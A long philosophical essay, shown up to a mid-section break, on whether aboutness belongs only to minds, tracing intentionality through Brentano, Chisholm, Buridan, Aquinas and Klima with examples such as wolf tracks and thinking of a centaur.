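# Is Aboutness Only in Minds? Intentionality from Aquinas to Artificial Systems

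## The question and the terms it needs

Intentionality, which philosophers also call aboutness, is the property of being about something or directed at something. A hunter's thought about a wolf has this property. The thought occurs in the hunter's head, but it is about a wolf that may be miles away. The word comes from the Latin *intendo*, to aim or point at. Medieval philosophers used it as a technical term, and Franz Brentano revived it in 1874.

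The wolf has also left tracks in the snow. The hunter can work out from their shape and spacing what sort of animal came through and which way it went, so the tracks too are, in some sense, about the wolf. Philosophers disagree over whether it is the same sense. The snow has no mind, and the tracks would be there even if no hunter ever came. If they are still about the wolf, then a thing can be about something without having a mind or depending on one.

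Pierre Jacob, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality*, defines intentionality as a power "of minds and mental states", which excludes wolf tracks by definition. Dennett and Haugeland (1987), in *Intentionality*, define it only as "aboutness", which leaves open whether things without minds can have it. They write that a belief can be about icebergs, but an iceberg is not about anything. Someone who thinks that tracks are about wolves could reply that the layers in the ice carry information about the snowfall that formed them.

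### Intending, and intensional with an s

Intentionality is easily confused with intending. Intending to do something is only one of the many states of mind that have intentionality. A shepherd who intends to shoot the wolf has a thought about it, and so does a shepherd who only remembers it from last winter.

An *intensional* context (spelled with an s) is a position in a sentence where swapping two names or descriptions of the same thing can make a true sentence false. Gyula Klima (2013), in *Three Myths of Intentionality Versus Some Medieval Philosophers*, uses the story of Oedipus, who wanted to marry Iocasta and did not want to marry his mother, although Iocasta was his mother. The position after "wanted to marry" is therefore intensional, but the position after "hit" is not, because Oedipus could not have hit Iocasta without hitting his mother, whatever he knew about her.

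Reports of thoughts often create such contexts, since people think of a thing under one description and may not know the others. An intensional report is not enough to show that the thing reported has intentionality, though philosophers have been tempted to use this feature of language as a test. Eight is necessarily greater than seven, and eight is the number of the planets, yet it is not necessary that there be more than seven planets. The position after "necessarily" is therefore intensional, but a necessity is not about anything in the way a thought is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point with laws of nature.

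### Two views of where aboutness belongs

On the psychological view, only mental states have aboutness in their own right, and anything else that has it derives it from them. A signpost is about the next village because people put it up and read it that way. Without people, it would be a piece of painted wood. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* presents the usual case for this view through similar examples. A sound is a word only if a speaker or a community has given it a meaning, and a painting has a subject only if the painter meant it to, so all aboutness seems to originate in minds.

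On the broad view, things without minds can also have aboutness, through some natural relation or directedness. The tracks are about the wolf because the wolf's paws shaped them, even if fresh snow covers them before anyone sees them.

Brentano held that all mental phenomena, and only mental phenomena, have intentionality, a claim now known as Brentano's thesis. On Klima's reading, the thirteenth-century theologian Thomas Aquinas attributed intentionality to anything that carries information about something, including the air between a coloured wall and an eye. In *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, the American philosopher Fred Dretske (1983) attributed some intentionality to voltmeters, thermometers and radios, and thought people differ from these in degree. Klima sides with the medieval authors and calls the idea that intentionality distinguishes the mental from the non-mental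 a modern myth.

Brentano's thesis claims both that *all* mental phenomena are about something and that *only* mental phenomena are. The dispute over the first claim concerns what a pain or a low mood could be about, and the tracks don't bear on it. They threaten the second claim. At first sight, so do sentences, which are not mental but are plainly about things. The standard reply is that sentences get their aboutness from minds. This reply works less well for tracks, because it is hard to say whose mind theirs would come from.

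### More than a word

This disagreement is about more than vocabulary. Even if we used "about" only for thoughts and said that tracks "carry information", we would still disagree about whether the aboutness of thought is the same kind of thing as the aboutness of tracks, with something added, or a different kind of thing.

Klima argues that the aboutness of thought "in principle does not differ" from that of information in things that cannot think. Light from a wolf's body carries information about the wolf before it reaches any eye. The eye receives the information, memory stores it, imagination rearranges it, and the intellect draws general concepts from it. On his account, the aboutness was therefore there before the animal or the person did anything, and cognition contributes a way of using it.

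The argument depends on the premise that processing adds no new kind of aboutness, which a defender of the psychological view will reject. Dretske once described his project as baking a mental cake from physical yeast and flour. His critics can use the image too, because baking produces something different in kind from its ingredients, and they can say the same of processing.

Those critics can also point to ways in which thoughts and tracks differ. Dennett and Haugeland list three peculiarities of the relation between a state of mind and its object:

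- What a belief is about settles which belief it is. A belief that a frog is green cannot turn into a belief that a house is green and remain the same belief.
- The object need not exist. Children believe in Santa Claus.
- It matters how one describes the object. Someone can hope that Jones will marry his sister without hoping that the Mad Strangler will, even if Jones is the Mad Strangler.

Tracks have only one of the features on this list, and only in part. A carved boot could leave a hollow of exactly the same shape, so the shape alone does not settle what the hollow is about. The object must also have existed, since only a wolf can leave wolf tracks. Tracks are partly sensitive to description, however. Suppose the wolf happens to be the oldest animal in the valley. The tracks can carry the information that a wolf passed without carrying the information that the valley's oldest animal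 passed, because nothing in the print depends on the animal's being the oldest. Dretske took this partial match as evidence that information already has a low grade of intentionality, but an opponent can take the two failures as evidence that it has none.

The choice affects how one would explain thought. If Klima and Dretske are right, one starts with information, which is everywhere, and asks what learning and use add to it. Dretske called information the raw material of minds. He wanted to explain it without assuming a mind to interpret it, because interpretation was one of the things he hoped to explain. If the aboutness of thought is of another kind, a complete account of how information gets from the wolf to the brain could still fail to explain how anyone comes to think about a wolf.

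### Four questions to keep apart

Much of the trouble comes from running together questions that can have different answers for the same thing. Four of them matter most:

1. Does the thing carry information about something?
2. Can it be wrong about it?
3. Is it about something for the thing itself?
4. Does the thing have a mind?

The wolf's tracks carry **information**. For Dretske, roughly, a signal carries information about the conditions on which it depends in a regular, lawful way. If large dogs in the same wood leave identical prints, the prints carry only the information that a large canine passed, not that a wolf did. But a thought can be about something without carrying information about it. Dretske imagines a man who believes almost anything people tell him, for example that there are three elephants in your backyard. His belief is about elephants and your backyard, but nobody could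 learn from it what is in the yard.

**Error.** If the hunter takes dog prints for a wolf's, only the hunter is wrong. Paul Grice (1957), in *Meaning*, points out that nobody can say "Those spots meant measles, but he hadn't got measles," because if he had no measles, the spots did not mean measles. Grice contrasts such cases with three rings on a bus bell, which mean that the bus is full even when the conductor rings them on a half-empty bus. Beliefs and maps can be wrong in the same way. Dretske observes that a patch of blue ink means water even where the map-maker has slipped and the ground is dry. A map has no mind, so a thing can be wrong without having one, at least where people have given it a function.

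Information is **for the thing itself** when the thing that receives it uses it in its own life. A wolf's tracks make no difference to the snow that holds them, but a deer that catches the wolf's scent runs. Klima distinguishes cognitive subjects from other things by this use of information, but he does not make it a condition of aboutness. In an article from Fordham University, he says that a reflection in a mirror and a picture of a unicorn are about what they represent, although they have no cognition of it.

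Of his two examples, the reflection supports the broad view better than the picture does. The reflection depends on the thing in front of the mirror, as tracks depend on the wolf. A picture of a unicorn can't depend on a unicorn in this way, because there are no unicorns. A defender of the psychological view will say that the picture is about unicorns because a painter was thinking of them, so the picture gives the broad view little support.

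"For the thing itself" also has a weaker and a stronger reading. The weaker requires the thing to use the information in its own activity, as the deer does, while the stronger requires it to be aware of what the information is about. Klima says modern philosophers assume that intentionality involves consciousness of its object, which is close to the stronger reading. A thing could meet the weaker condition and fail the stronger, so whether it counts as having intentionality can depend on which reading a philosopher has in mind.

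**Mind.** People who agree on every fact about an animal can still disagree about whether aboutness exists only in minds, because they count different things as mental. Most modern philosophers count a wolf's seeing and smelling as mental. Medieval philosophers, as Klima explains, strictly used the word "mind" only for the operations of a soul with intellect and will, so a wolf perceives, remembers and imagines without having a mind in that sense. On their usage, animal perception is already an example of aboutness outside the mind. The tracks in the snow are a harder test, because snow doesn't have a mind on anyone's usage.

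Brentano's thesis ties aboutness to having a mind, so the answer to the last question settles the rest. On the broad view, carrying information can be enough for aboutness, and the other three questions concern additional properties that some things have. One could also take a middle position, holding that something must be able to be wrong to be about anything, but leaving open whether only minds can be wrong.

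### Original and derived intentionality

Philosophers say that a thing has original intentionality if it is about something on its own, and derived intentionality if it is about something because people use or interpret it that way. In Dennett and Haugeland's example, a row of ink marks is about Napoleon because it is a sentence in a language whose speakers have beliefs about Napoleon and want to communicate them. On the psychological view, thoughts have original intentionality, and all other intentionality derives from theirs.

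The tracks fit awkwardly into this division. People can use them, but the connection between print and paw exists whether or not anyone does. So if the tracks are about the wolf at all, their aboutness is original. This means only that nobody gave it to them. They can have it even if they cannot be wrong and mean nothing to the snow. The two views then disagree about whether anything without a mind has original intentionality.

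Some philosophers distrust the division between original and derived aboutness. Dennett rejects any sharp line between them because he thinks our own aboutness is a product of natural selection. If he is right, we also need to explain how minds got the aboutness that, on the standard account, they give to other things.

Dennett and Haugeland also show why the distinction appeals to people who think about machines. A printed encyclopedia has derived intentionality. If someone puts its contents into a computer that answers typed questions, a naive user may feel that somebody is there, but on the usual view the machine is still a tool and its answers still get their aboutness from us. Many have concluded that no artifact could have more than derived intentionality. Dennett and Haugeland think this conclusion rests on a persuasive theme that "is not really an argument". An artificial system needs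 a mind to have aboutness of its own on the psychological view, but not on the broad view.

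## Thinking of a centaur: Brentano's psychological view

A hunter who has followed wolf tracks all morning sits down to rest and daydreams about a centaur. The daydream is about something, just as his thought of the wolf was, but no centaur ever left a print. If aboutness were the kind of connection that holds between a paw and its print, it would be hard to see how the daydream could be about anything. Many philosophers consider such cases the best reason to think that only minds have aboutness. They often credit this argument to Brentano, but he reached his thesis in a different way and addressed the problem of thinking about things that don't exist only decades later.

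### The passage of 1874

Brentano wanted to give psychology a subject matter of its own, so he looked for a feature that every mental phenomenon has and no physical phenomenon shares. In *Psychology from an Empirical Standpoint* (1874, English edition 2014), he variously described this feature as the "intentional (or mental) inexistence of an object", a relation to a content, and a direction toward an object.

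Brentano used "inexistence" to mean existence *in* something, not non-existence. When someone hears a chord, the chord as heard exists in the hearing. Tim Crane, in *Brentano's concept of intentional inexistence*, urges readers to take this literally, because later philosophers have tended to explain it away. On Crane's account, the other two phrases name the same feature, since in 1874 Brentano did not distinguish the content of a thought from its object. Brentano's student Kasimir Twardowski later did. In Twardowski's terms, the content of the hunter's daydream is part of the daydream, while its object would be the centaur itself.

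Brentano divided mental phenomena into three classes by the way they contain their objects. In a *presentation*, something merely appears to us, as when we see a colour or imagine a centaur. In a *judgment*, we affirm or deny something, and Brentano thought this was always the existence of a thing. On his view, to judge that it is raining is to acknowledge rain, and to judge that there are no centaurs is to reject centaurs. The third class, *love and hate*, includes all emotion, desire and will. Judgments and emotions both depend on presentations, because nobody can fear a centaur, or deny that there is one, without in some way having a centaur in mind.

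Brentano's thesis was that *all* mental phenomena have objects and that *only* mental phenomena do. He needed both claims to distinguish psychology from the other sciences. The broad view conflicts only with the second.

### What Brentano meant by a physical phenomenon

The second claim is about appearances, though modern readers usually take it to cover stones, snow and brains. Brentano's examples of physical phenomena are a colour, a figure, a landscape that he sees, a chord that he hears, warmth, cold and an odour. He counted these, along with mental phenomena, among the data of consciousness. He believed that a real world causes the appearances, but that science could study only the appearances.

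So when Brentano denied that physical phenomena have objects, he was comparing the hearing of a chord with the chord heard, not a hunter with a patch of snow. He found an object only in the hearing. He called colours and sounds signs of the reality that produces them, which is close to how a defender of the broad view talks about tracks, but he evidently did not think that being a sign of a cause was enough for having an object.

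The thesis philosophers now debate, that no mindless *thing* has aboutness in its own right, therefore derives from Brentano's but needs its own argument, because the difference between hearing and a sound doesn't settle whether tracks are about wolves. Crane adds in a later essay, *Brentano on intentionality*, that Brentano did not use his criterion against physicalism, the view that everything is physical, although twentieth-century philosophers often cited him as if he had.

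### A relation with one end missing

The argument from the centaur is short:

1. If one thing stands in a relation to another, both things exist.
2. The hunter is thinking of a centaur, and no centaur exists.
3. His thinking of a centaur is therefore not a relation between him and a centaur.

The first premise is attractive because of cases like hitting. The hunter can't hit a centaur, because there is nothing there to hit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point with kissing. If Cleopatra kissed Caesar, there must have been a Caesar, but a criminologist can admire Sherlock Holmes, who doesn't exist. The psychological view also depends on causing, resembling and carrying information being like hitting in this respect. They seem to be, so none of them could connect the hunter with a centaur.

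In 1874 Brentano had no difficulty explaining how we can think of things that don't exist. He took the objects of thought to be appearances within the thinking, and this applied to Paris as much as to Pegasus. The problem arose when he came to hold that we think of things themselves, after some of his students had argued that the object of a thought must lie beyond the thought. Edmund Husserl, another of his students, wrote that the god Jupiter exists neither in the mind of the person who thinks of him nor outside it, so that only the thinking exists.

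In 1911 Brentano reissued part of his book with an appendix on this question. He observed that if one house is larger than another, both must exist, and the same is true of a cause and its effect. But when someone thinks of something, only the thinker has to exist. Someone who correctly denies that there are centaurs is thinking of centaurs, and the denial is correct only if there are none. Brentano concluded that mental reference may only resemble a relation, and he suggested calling it "quasi-relational".

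Uriah Kriegel, in *The Epistemology of Intentionality*, explains the point with Bigfoot. If we say that Bigfoot is bigger than a gorilla, we can mean that he would be bigger if he existed. But if we say that Jane is thinking of Bigfoot, we mean that she is thinking of him now, not that she would be if he existed. Kriegel reads Brentano as holding that the sentence about Jane describes her alone and classifies her as a Bigfoot-thinker. One might compare "Jane is dancing a waltz", which describes how she is moving and doesn't relate her to a further object, a waltz.

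Crane complains that the word "quasi-relational" does little more than draw attention to what needs explaining. That seems right, since Brentano had said what thinking of a centaur is not, and his positive account amounts to saying that some people are centaur-thinkers.

His remark is still awkward for the broad view, because that view started from a real relation. The tracks are about the wolf because the wolf made them, and Brentano explicitly listed cause and effect among the relations that require both terms to exist. A defender of the broad view could reply that the thought of a centaur is built from thoughts of horses and men, which are related to real things. Or she could look for a natural directedness that needs no existing target. Some philosophers find this in the powers of physical things, such as salt's power to dissolve even if it stays dry forever. If neither attempt works,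 she would have to say that thoughts of centaurs and tracks of wolves are "about" things in two different senses, which is roughly her opponents' position.

The argument shows that thinking of a centaur is not a relation to a centaur, but it doesn't rule out that the thinking depends on natural relations. It also doesn't show that only a mind could be directed at what does not exist. That would take a separate argument, which philosophers hoped for some time to find in the grammar of sentences about the mind.

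### Chisholm's sentences

Roderick Chisholm did more than anyone to bring Brentano's thesis into English-language philosophy in the 1950s. In the chapter *Intentional Inexistence*, he took Brentano to mean that states such as hoping and seeking can have objects that do not exist. Diogenes, for example, could have looked for an honest man even if there were none. This misreads what Brentano wrote in 1874, but most analytic philosophers came to understand him this way.

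Chisholm turned the thesis into one about sentences, which had the advantage that anyone could check it without looking into their own mind. In the version given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a sentence reports something intentional if it passes one of three tests:

- Neither the sentence nor its denial implies that the thing it names exists, or that it doesn't. "Diogenes is looking for an honest man" passes.
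- Swapping two names of the same thing can turn the sentence from true to false.
- The sentence contains a "that" clause, and neither the sentence nor its denial implies that the clause is true. "The hunter believes that a wolf passed" would be an example.

*Chisholm on Brentano's thesis* explains that Chisholm defended two claims at different times. One was that all and only psychological sentences are intentional. The other was that no intentional psychological sentence is equivalent to a non-intentional sentence, so a description of behaviour, for instance, could not replace one.

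As a criterion of the mental, the tests fail in both directions. Suppose a woman once saw the French writer Romain Gary in the street. Gary also published as Ajar, so she saw Ajar, whether she knew it or not. There must also have been a man there for her to see. A report of what she saw therefore passes none of the tests, yet seeing is among Brentano's first examples of a mental phenomenon. Knowledge is also a problem, because Tom can't know that Cicero denounced Catiline unless Cicero did. One could answer that seeing and knowing have only a weak form of intentionality, or none, but then the criterion no longer picks out the mental.

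Other sentences pass even though they are not about minds. For example, the sentence about eight and the number of the planets passes the second test.

Even a test without exceptions would have left the main question open. Kriegel objects that Chisholm offers symptoms by which we might recognise intentionality but doesn't explain what it is. And even if we can't translate sentences about beliefs into other terms, it doesn't follow that aboutness is a special feature of minds. The American philosopher W. V. Quine agreed with Chisholm that there was no such translation. He thought one could either accept a separate science of intention and give up physicalism, or keep physicalism and treat talk of beliefs and desires as baseless. Quine preferred to keep physicalism.

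### What the centaur is

Klima calls the idea that thoughts of centaurs concern a special class of objects with a lesser kind of existence the "ontological myth". Alexius Meinong, also a student of Brentano's, is the usual target. He held that some objects do not exist but still have the properties people ascribe to them. On his view, the fountain of youth is a fountain whose water confers everlasting life, even though it does not exist. On this view the hunter's thought has an object, and we can reason about it in the ordinary way. For example, if the Greeks worshipped Zeus, then they worshipped something.

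Bertrand Russell found Meinong's theory intolerable because it counts golden mountains and round squares as objects. Later philosophers have repaired the theory in several ways. Ernst Mally, who studied with Meinong, proposed that the fountain of youth is an abstract object that is "determined" by the property of being a fountain but does not have that property in the normal sense. A round square then involves no contradiction, since nothing is actually both round and square. But on this view the centaur does not have hooves in the normal sense either, and the hunter surely took himself to be thinking of a creature that does.

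Russell and Quine tried to get rid of such objects by rewriting the sentences that seem to mention them. Russell would take "The centaur in my yard is asleep" to mean that there is exactly one centaur in my yard and it is asleep. This is false, and we can explain why without assuming that there is a centaur. He treated names such as "Zeus" the same way, as abbreviated descriptions. Quine held that people are committed to the existence of whatever their statements of the form "there is something that..." must range over, so a suitable paraphrase can remove the commitment. But "The Greeks worshipped Zeus" is false on Russell's analysis, and most people would say that it is true.

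Brentano did not follow Meinong. In 1911 he acknowledged that people say a centaur is half man and half horse, but he compared this with saying that the sun rises. He regarded the statement about the centaur as a convenient way of speaking, which means only that somebody is thinking of a centaur.

### Buridan's wider reference

Klima finds a better answer in the medieval logician John Buridan, who held that a word can keep its meaning while its reference changes with the sentence around it. Klima imagines telling his graduate class that an hour ago some students in this room were undergraduates. He may mean the people now in front of him or the undergraduates who sat there an hour before. The past tense widens the reference of "students in this room", an effect medieval logicians called *ampliation*. In the same way, "Dinosaurs roamed the earth" is about dinosaurs, which were ordinary animals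 and are now nothing.

Verbs such as "think", "know" and "mean" widen reference further, to past, future and merely possible things. Buridan says he can think of a rose even if no rose exists. He rejects the inference from "the word 'rose' signifies something that does not exist" to "something is nothing", because "something" covers past and future things in the premise but only present ones in the conclusion.

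The same holds for centaurs. In "A centaur is browsing in my backyard" the word "centaur" refers to nothing, but in "I imagined a centaur browsing in my backyard" it refers to what Klima imagined. Klima says that what he imagined is not a thing at all, because a fictitious entity is no more an entity than a fake diamond is a diamond. We can still ask what the word means, and somebody can answer by describing the creature.

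A follower of Meinong may feel that Klima has adopted Meinong's view and merely refused to count its objects. Klima would reply that what "something" ranges over varies from sentence to sentence, and that the puzzle arises only for logicians who insist on a single fixed range. Whether this reply satisfies readers will depend on whether they think a word can refer successfully to what is nothing. Round squares also remain a difficulty, because they could never exist, so extending reference to possible things does not include them.

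Buridan goes further and explains how we think of such things by means of concepts. We form the concepts of a man and a horse from men and horses we have met, and we combine them into the concept of a centaur. No centaur exists, but if one did, it would be put together in a certain way from a man and a horse. Klima compares the process to making a new picture with Photoshop. Somebody could presumably combine the concepts *round* and *square* as well, although nothing could fit the resulting concept.

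Concepts also explain how Oedipus could want to marry Iocasta without wanting to marry his mother. The position after "wanted to marry" is intensional, and Klima's "logical myth" is the belief that such cases somehow defy logic. Buridan held that a word after a verb for a mental act refers to its object and also, indirectly, to the concept through which the person thinks of it. Oedipus thought of Iocasta as Iocasta and not as his mother. Replacing "Iocasta" with "his mother" brings in a concept that played no part in his wanting, which is why a true sentence can become false. Hitting does not work through a concept, so he could not hit Iocasta without hitting his mother.

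### Does this bring the mind back in?

Klima uses Buridan to support the broad view, and to some extent Buridan does support it. If centaurs need no realm of their own, one motive for treating aboutness as something outside nature disappears. Some of the widening also has nothing to do with minds, since Klima's sentence could refer to the undergraduates because of its past tense rather than a verb of thinking. Tracks, too, are about an animal that has gone and may since have died.

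The centaur is different because there were no centaurs in the past, and the verb that widened the reference was "imagined". Buridan says that fire does not use a concept to heat water, nor a stone to hit the ground. Klima accepts that working through concepts is characteristic of mental acts, and in a footnote he goes further, tracing our ability to talk about non-actual situations to our ability to think about them. So this account explains how anything can be about a centaur by appeal to conceptual thought, which tracks and air lack.

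Klima can reply that a concept is only highly processed information. The ingredients of the centaur came from real men and horses through the eyes, and they were about something before anyone combined them. He can add that combining them does not require a mind in the medieval sense, since it happens in imagination, which wolves also have. He says a hungry wolf must be able to represent a meal it has not yet caught, or it will die.

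This is a good reply to someone who thinks that only an intellect could think of a centaur, but it is weaker against the modern psychological view, whose defenders count a wolf's imagination as mental. It also doesn't explain what makes a combination represent one possible creature, rather than being merely the remains of two actual ones. Suppose a flood washes a man's footprint and a horse's hoofprint into one mark. The mark carries some information about a man and a horse, but nobody would say that it is about a centaur. Buridan would say that the mark lacks a concept. This removes the mystery about the centaur, but leaves open how the thinker's concepts come to be about anything. If Klima could explain concepts without presupposing that they are about things, the broad view would have its account of the centaur.

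### Pains and moods

The best-known objection to Brentano's claim that all mental phenomena have objects is that pain doesn't seem to be about anything. Brentano saw this difficulty in 1874. He admitted that someone who gets a burn may feel only pain and no warmth, so that nothing seems to be presented to them. He replied that we feel pain in a place, such as a foot or a hand, so at least a location appears to us. He thought that a sensory quality, comparable to a colour or a sound, also appears there, and that we confuse this quality with our dislike of it. We don't confuse a shrill note with the displeasure of hearing it, and he thought the same distinction applies to a burn, although it is harder to draw.

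That answer is fair for burns, but not all Brentano scholars accept that sensations fit his description. Ion Tănăsescu argues that "direction toward an object" does not apply to sensations, and that Brentano in effect used two concepts of the mental, one broad and one narrow.

Moods are harder, because they have no location. Mark Textor (2017), in *Brentano's Empiricism and the Philosophy of Intentionality*, illustrates the objection with Jacques, whose depression is a mental state but does not seem to be about anything. One could reply that his depression is about everything, since his work, his friends and the coming week all look bleak to him. But Jacques might say that nothing in particular looks bleak and that he simply feels low, and it is not obvious how anyone could show that he was wrong.

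Textor replies that such objections mistake the kind of claim Brentano was making. Brentano did not mean to define the mental in more basic terms, which he thought was as impossible as defining red for a blind man. He used phrases such as "having an object" to direct our attention, as a wine taster might ask whether we notice a hint of hay. Textor shows that these phrases would fail as a definition, because something is digested in digestion just as something is loved in love, yet digestion is not mental. This reading protects Brentano from counterexamples to his wording, but it helps less with Jacques, who may attend carefully to his low mood and still find no object in it.

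### Consciousness as the source

Present-day philosophers who think that intentionality comes from consciousness have taken up Brentano's idea that we know aboutness from our own experience. Galen Strawson, Terence Horgan and John Tienson, Angela Mendelovici and Kriegel have all defended versions of this theory of *phenomenal intentionality*. Their versions differ, but they agree that the basic kind of aboutness, from which any other kind derives, belongs to conscious experience. When the hunter daydreams, a centaur appears to him, and on this view its appearing that way is enough to make his experience about a centaur, without any further connection to anything outside.

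One argument for the theory starts from the fact that we can think of a centaur even though none exists. Dretske and others tried to identify aboutness with some natural relation between brain states and things in the environment. Kriegel thinks they never gave a satisfactory account of error or imagination because in some of these cases there is nothing for the thinker to be related to. A natural relation may accompany an accurate thought, but whatever makes it a thought about something must also be present when a thought is inaccurate.

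Horgan and Tienson ask us to imagine a duplicate of the hunter, a being whose experience has always matched the hunter's though its surroundings are entirely different. It might be a brain in a vat that has never had any contact with horses. When a centaur appears to the hunter, a centaur appears to the duplicate. If their experiences have that much in common, it seems the two must share some aboutness, and they can't have got it from their surroundings. The argument also bears on the suggestion that the daydream borrows its aboutness from real horses, because the duplicate has never had contact with any.

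A defender of the broad view will probably deny that the duplicate thinks of centaurs. If the duplicate has never had any contact with horses, she may ask what makes its experience as of something half horse, rather than just a pattern of colour and shape that we would describe that way. Replying that this is simply how the experience is for the duplicate only repeats the theory. The example's persuasiveness therefore depends a good deal on what the reader already thinks.

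Beliefs raise a different objection. While the hunter daydreams about a centaur, he still believes that wolves are dangerous, though nothing in his experience has to do with wolves. Brentano could ignore this because he thought that all mental phenomena are conscious, but few philosophers would now agree. His successors usually say that such a belief has its aboutness derivatively, through its connection with conscious thoughts. But then much of what we ordinarily call thinking has only derivative aboutness, and an opponent can ask why a connection with consciousness should give a belief its aboutness if a connection with a wolf could not.

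Kriegel himself also raises a problem of method. Philosophers like to study a feature of experience by comparing an experience that has it with one that lacks it. If every experience has intentionality, no such comparison is possible. They could compare experiences with things that are not experiences, but these differ in many other ways too, five of which Brentano listed. So, on this theory, we have to recognise intentionality in ourselves without ever having an experience that lacks it.

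If the theory is true, a system without experience has no aboutness of its own. It might keep a perfect record of every wolf in the valley, predict where each would go next and warn the shepherds in time, and still be about wolves only in the way a signpost is about a village. Better information or more complicated processing would not change this unless it also brought experience. But the theory does not settle which systems have experience. Two people who accept it could disagree about whether an insect is ever aware of anything, and so about whether anything in the insect is about the flower it is flying to.

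## Colour in the air and a seal in wax: Aquinas and Klima

When someone looks at a red wall, the red reaches the eye without turning the eye or the air in between red. Thomas Aquinas explained this by distinguishing two ways in which a form such as red can exist. In the wall, red has *esse naturale*, natural being, and makes the wall red. In the air and the eye, it has *esse intentionale*, intentional being, and is present without making anything red. Brentano took his vocabulary from this tradition, but Aquinas applied it to air, which no one thinks has a mind. Klima concludes that Aquinas would have rejected Brentano's thesis. Other scholars have read Aquinas as agreeing with Brentano.

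### From the wall to the intellect

Aquinas got his account of change from Aristotle. For both, a form is what makes a thing be of some kind or have some quality, and matter is what receives the form. A kettle gets hot by receiving the form of heat. Brower and Brower-Toland (2008), in *Aquinas on Mental Representation*, explain that Aquinas treated perceiving and thinking as changes of this sort, since nobody always perceives everything they could. But if a kettle that receives heat becomes hot, an eye that receives red should become red. There must be another way to receive a form, because a person can get hot without perceiving heat and perceive heat without getting hot.

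Aristotle held that a sense receives forms "without matter", as wax takes the imprint of a signet ring without taking its iron or gold. In his commentary on Aristotle's *De anima* (*On the Soul*), which aquinas.cc publishes in Latin and English, Aquinas objects that this seems true of everything. When fire heats air, the air doesn't take in any of the fire's matter either. So receiving forms "without matter" does not yet distinguish the senses from other things.

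Aquinas replies that the difference depends on how the receiver is disposed. Air can be hot in the same way as fire, so when fire heats it, the heat exists in the air as it did in the fire. Aquinas says that the air in a way receives matter too, because it acquires the same material disposition. An eye is not disposed to colour as a stone is, so it becomes like the stone in form only, and the colour has intentional being in the eye. The stone acts on the eye only insofar as it is coloured, and honey acts on the tongue only insofar as it is sweet. Aquinas also calls this kind of being "spiritual", which can mislead a modern reader, since he insists in the same lecture that each sense has a bodily organ.

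Medieval philosophers called a form received in this way a *species*. In his commentary on *De sensu*, Aristotle's short work on the senses, Aquinas argues that the air must have the species of a colour and not the colour itself. Suppose one person looks across a room at a white wall while another looks at a black one, and their lines of sight cross. The air at the crossing point has to pass on both colours. Nothing can be fully white and fully black in the same place at once, yet both people see clearly, so the air cannot have either colour as a wall has it. Aquinas says that colour is "complete" in the wall and incomplete in the air, where its way of existing is close to mere potentiality. Opposites can exist together in potentiality, as they do in an unpainted board that could become white or black.

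Băltuță, in *From Intentionality to Immateriality*, adds a comparison with paint. If someone puts yellow paint on a red wall, the wall turns orange. If colours changed the air in the same way, the air in a bright room would take on all of them and turn black, and we could not see through it. She also quotes a test from Aquinas's *Summa contra Gentiles*. A form that exists perfectly in matter makes the thing actually be that way, as the form of fire makes something fire. A form without this effect exists in matter imperfectly, like colour in the air.

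In an animal, the species passes beyond the eye. On Klima's account of Aquinas, a "common sense" combines what the separate senses receive, so that the animal perceives one lasting thing, and an estimative power judges by instinct whether that thing is good or harmful. The resulting images, called phantasms, still represent particular things. Only human beings have an intellect, which abstracts from these images an *intelligible species*, a form that represents all things of a kind alike. Aquinas distinguishes two degrees of freedom from matter. Forms in the senses are free of the object's matter but still belong to a particular individual and need an organ, while forms in the intellect are free of both restrictions.

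### Who is a knower?

Aquinas writes in the *Summa Theologiae* (I.14.1) that knowers differ from non-knowers because a knower can have the form of something else besides its own. Taken alone, this would make a sheet of paper a knower, since it takes on the form of the ink when someone writes on it. Băltuță uses this example to explain why so many readers bring in intentional being (*esse intentionale*) here. They say the paper receives the ink's form materially, whereas a knower receives the known thing's form intentionally. On this common reading, intentional being distinguishes knowers from non-knowers, and Aquinas comes close to Brentano.

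Băltuță lists Anthony Kenny, Tim Crane, John Haldane, Anthony Lisska and Dominik Perler among those who read Aquinas's intentional being as existence in the mind. Kenny says that the same form makes a real horse a horse and makes the thought of a horse a thought of a horse. The form has natural being in the horse and intentional being in the mind. Crane makes the same point about a goat, and Haldane about a cat. The reading is still current. Taieb (2021), in *Brentano and the Medieval Distinction Between First and Second Intentions*, describes *esse intentionale* as the way objects exist when they are in the mind, and cites Aquinas's lecture on the senses. Pinheiro da Silva, in *Intention and Representation*, ties *esse intentionale* to the sense organ of a conscious organism.

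The air poses a problem because, for Aquinas, it has colour with intentional being but knows nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Representation in Medieval Philosophy* concludes that, because the air must somehow contain the colour, intentionality is not a mark of the mental for Aquinas.

Klima cites Haldane and Perler in support of his own, opposite interpretation, so either he or Băltuță appears to have misclassified them. Klima cites a 1983 work by Haldane, while Băltuță cites one from 1994. In the passage she quotes, Haldane says that a thought of a cat has the form of cat in *esse intentionale*. Klima could accept this, since Haldane does not say there that only thoughts have forms in this way. Kenny's and Crane's remarks are also compatible with Klima's interpretation. Lisska fits Băltuță's classification more clearly, since on her account he sees Aquinas's distinction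 as agreeing with Brentano's.

Perler's position is easier to check, because both of them cite the same 2002 book. His definition of a knower, which Băltuță quotes in German, requires that a thing be able to take on another thing's form without its matter and with intentional being, and that it have a natural power to grasp that form. Air arguably meets the first condition but certainly fails the second. So for Perler, as quoted, intentional being is necessary but not sufficient for being a knower. That is compatible with Klima's view, but Băltuță drops the second condition when she sums up the definition as an ability to take on forms in an intentional way.

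At the end of the same lecture on *De anima*, Aquinas himself asks what more there is to smelling than being affected by an odour, since air can be affected by an odour without smelling it. He answers that an odour affects the air so that the air can be smelled, or serves as a medium for smelling, while it affects an animal so that the animal smells it. The difference is that air lacks the power of sense. He makes the same point in the *De sensu* commentary against Democritus, who thought that seeing was just an image appearing in the pupil. Images also appear in mirrors, which don't see. The eye sees because it has the power of sight, and its smooth surface explains only the reflection.

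John Buridan, who disagreed with Aquinas about much else, gives the shortest version of the argument. If sensing meant the same as having the species of a sensible thing in oneself, then air would see, hear and smell. It does none of these, so sensing must be something more. Klima translated the passage from a draft edition for his 2013 article. Klima, Sobol and colleagues have since published the whole work as *John Buridan's Questions on Aristotle's De Anima* (2023).

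### Immateriality instead

Băltuță proposes instead that immateriality distinguishes knowers from other things. Later in the same *Summa* article that the common reading relies on, Aquinas says that a thing can know because it is immaterial, and that how it knows depends on how immaterial it is. In *De veritate* he says that degrees of immateriality are degrees of cognition.

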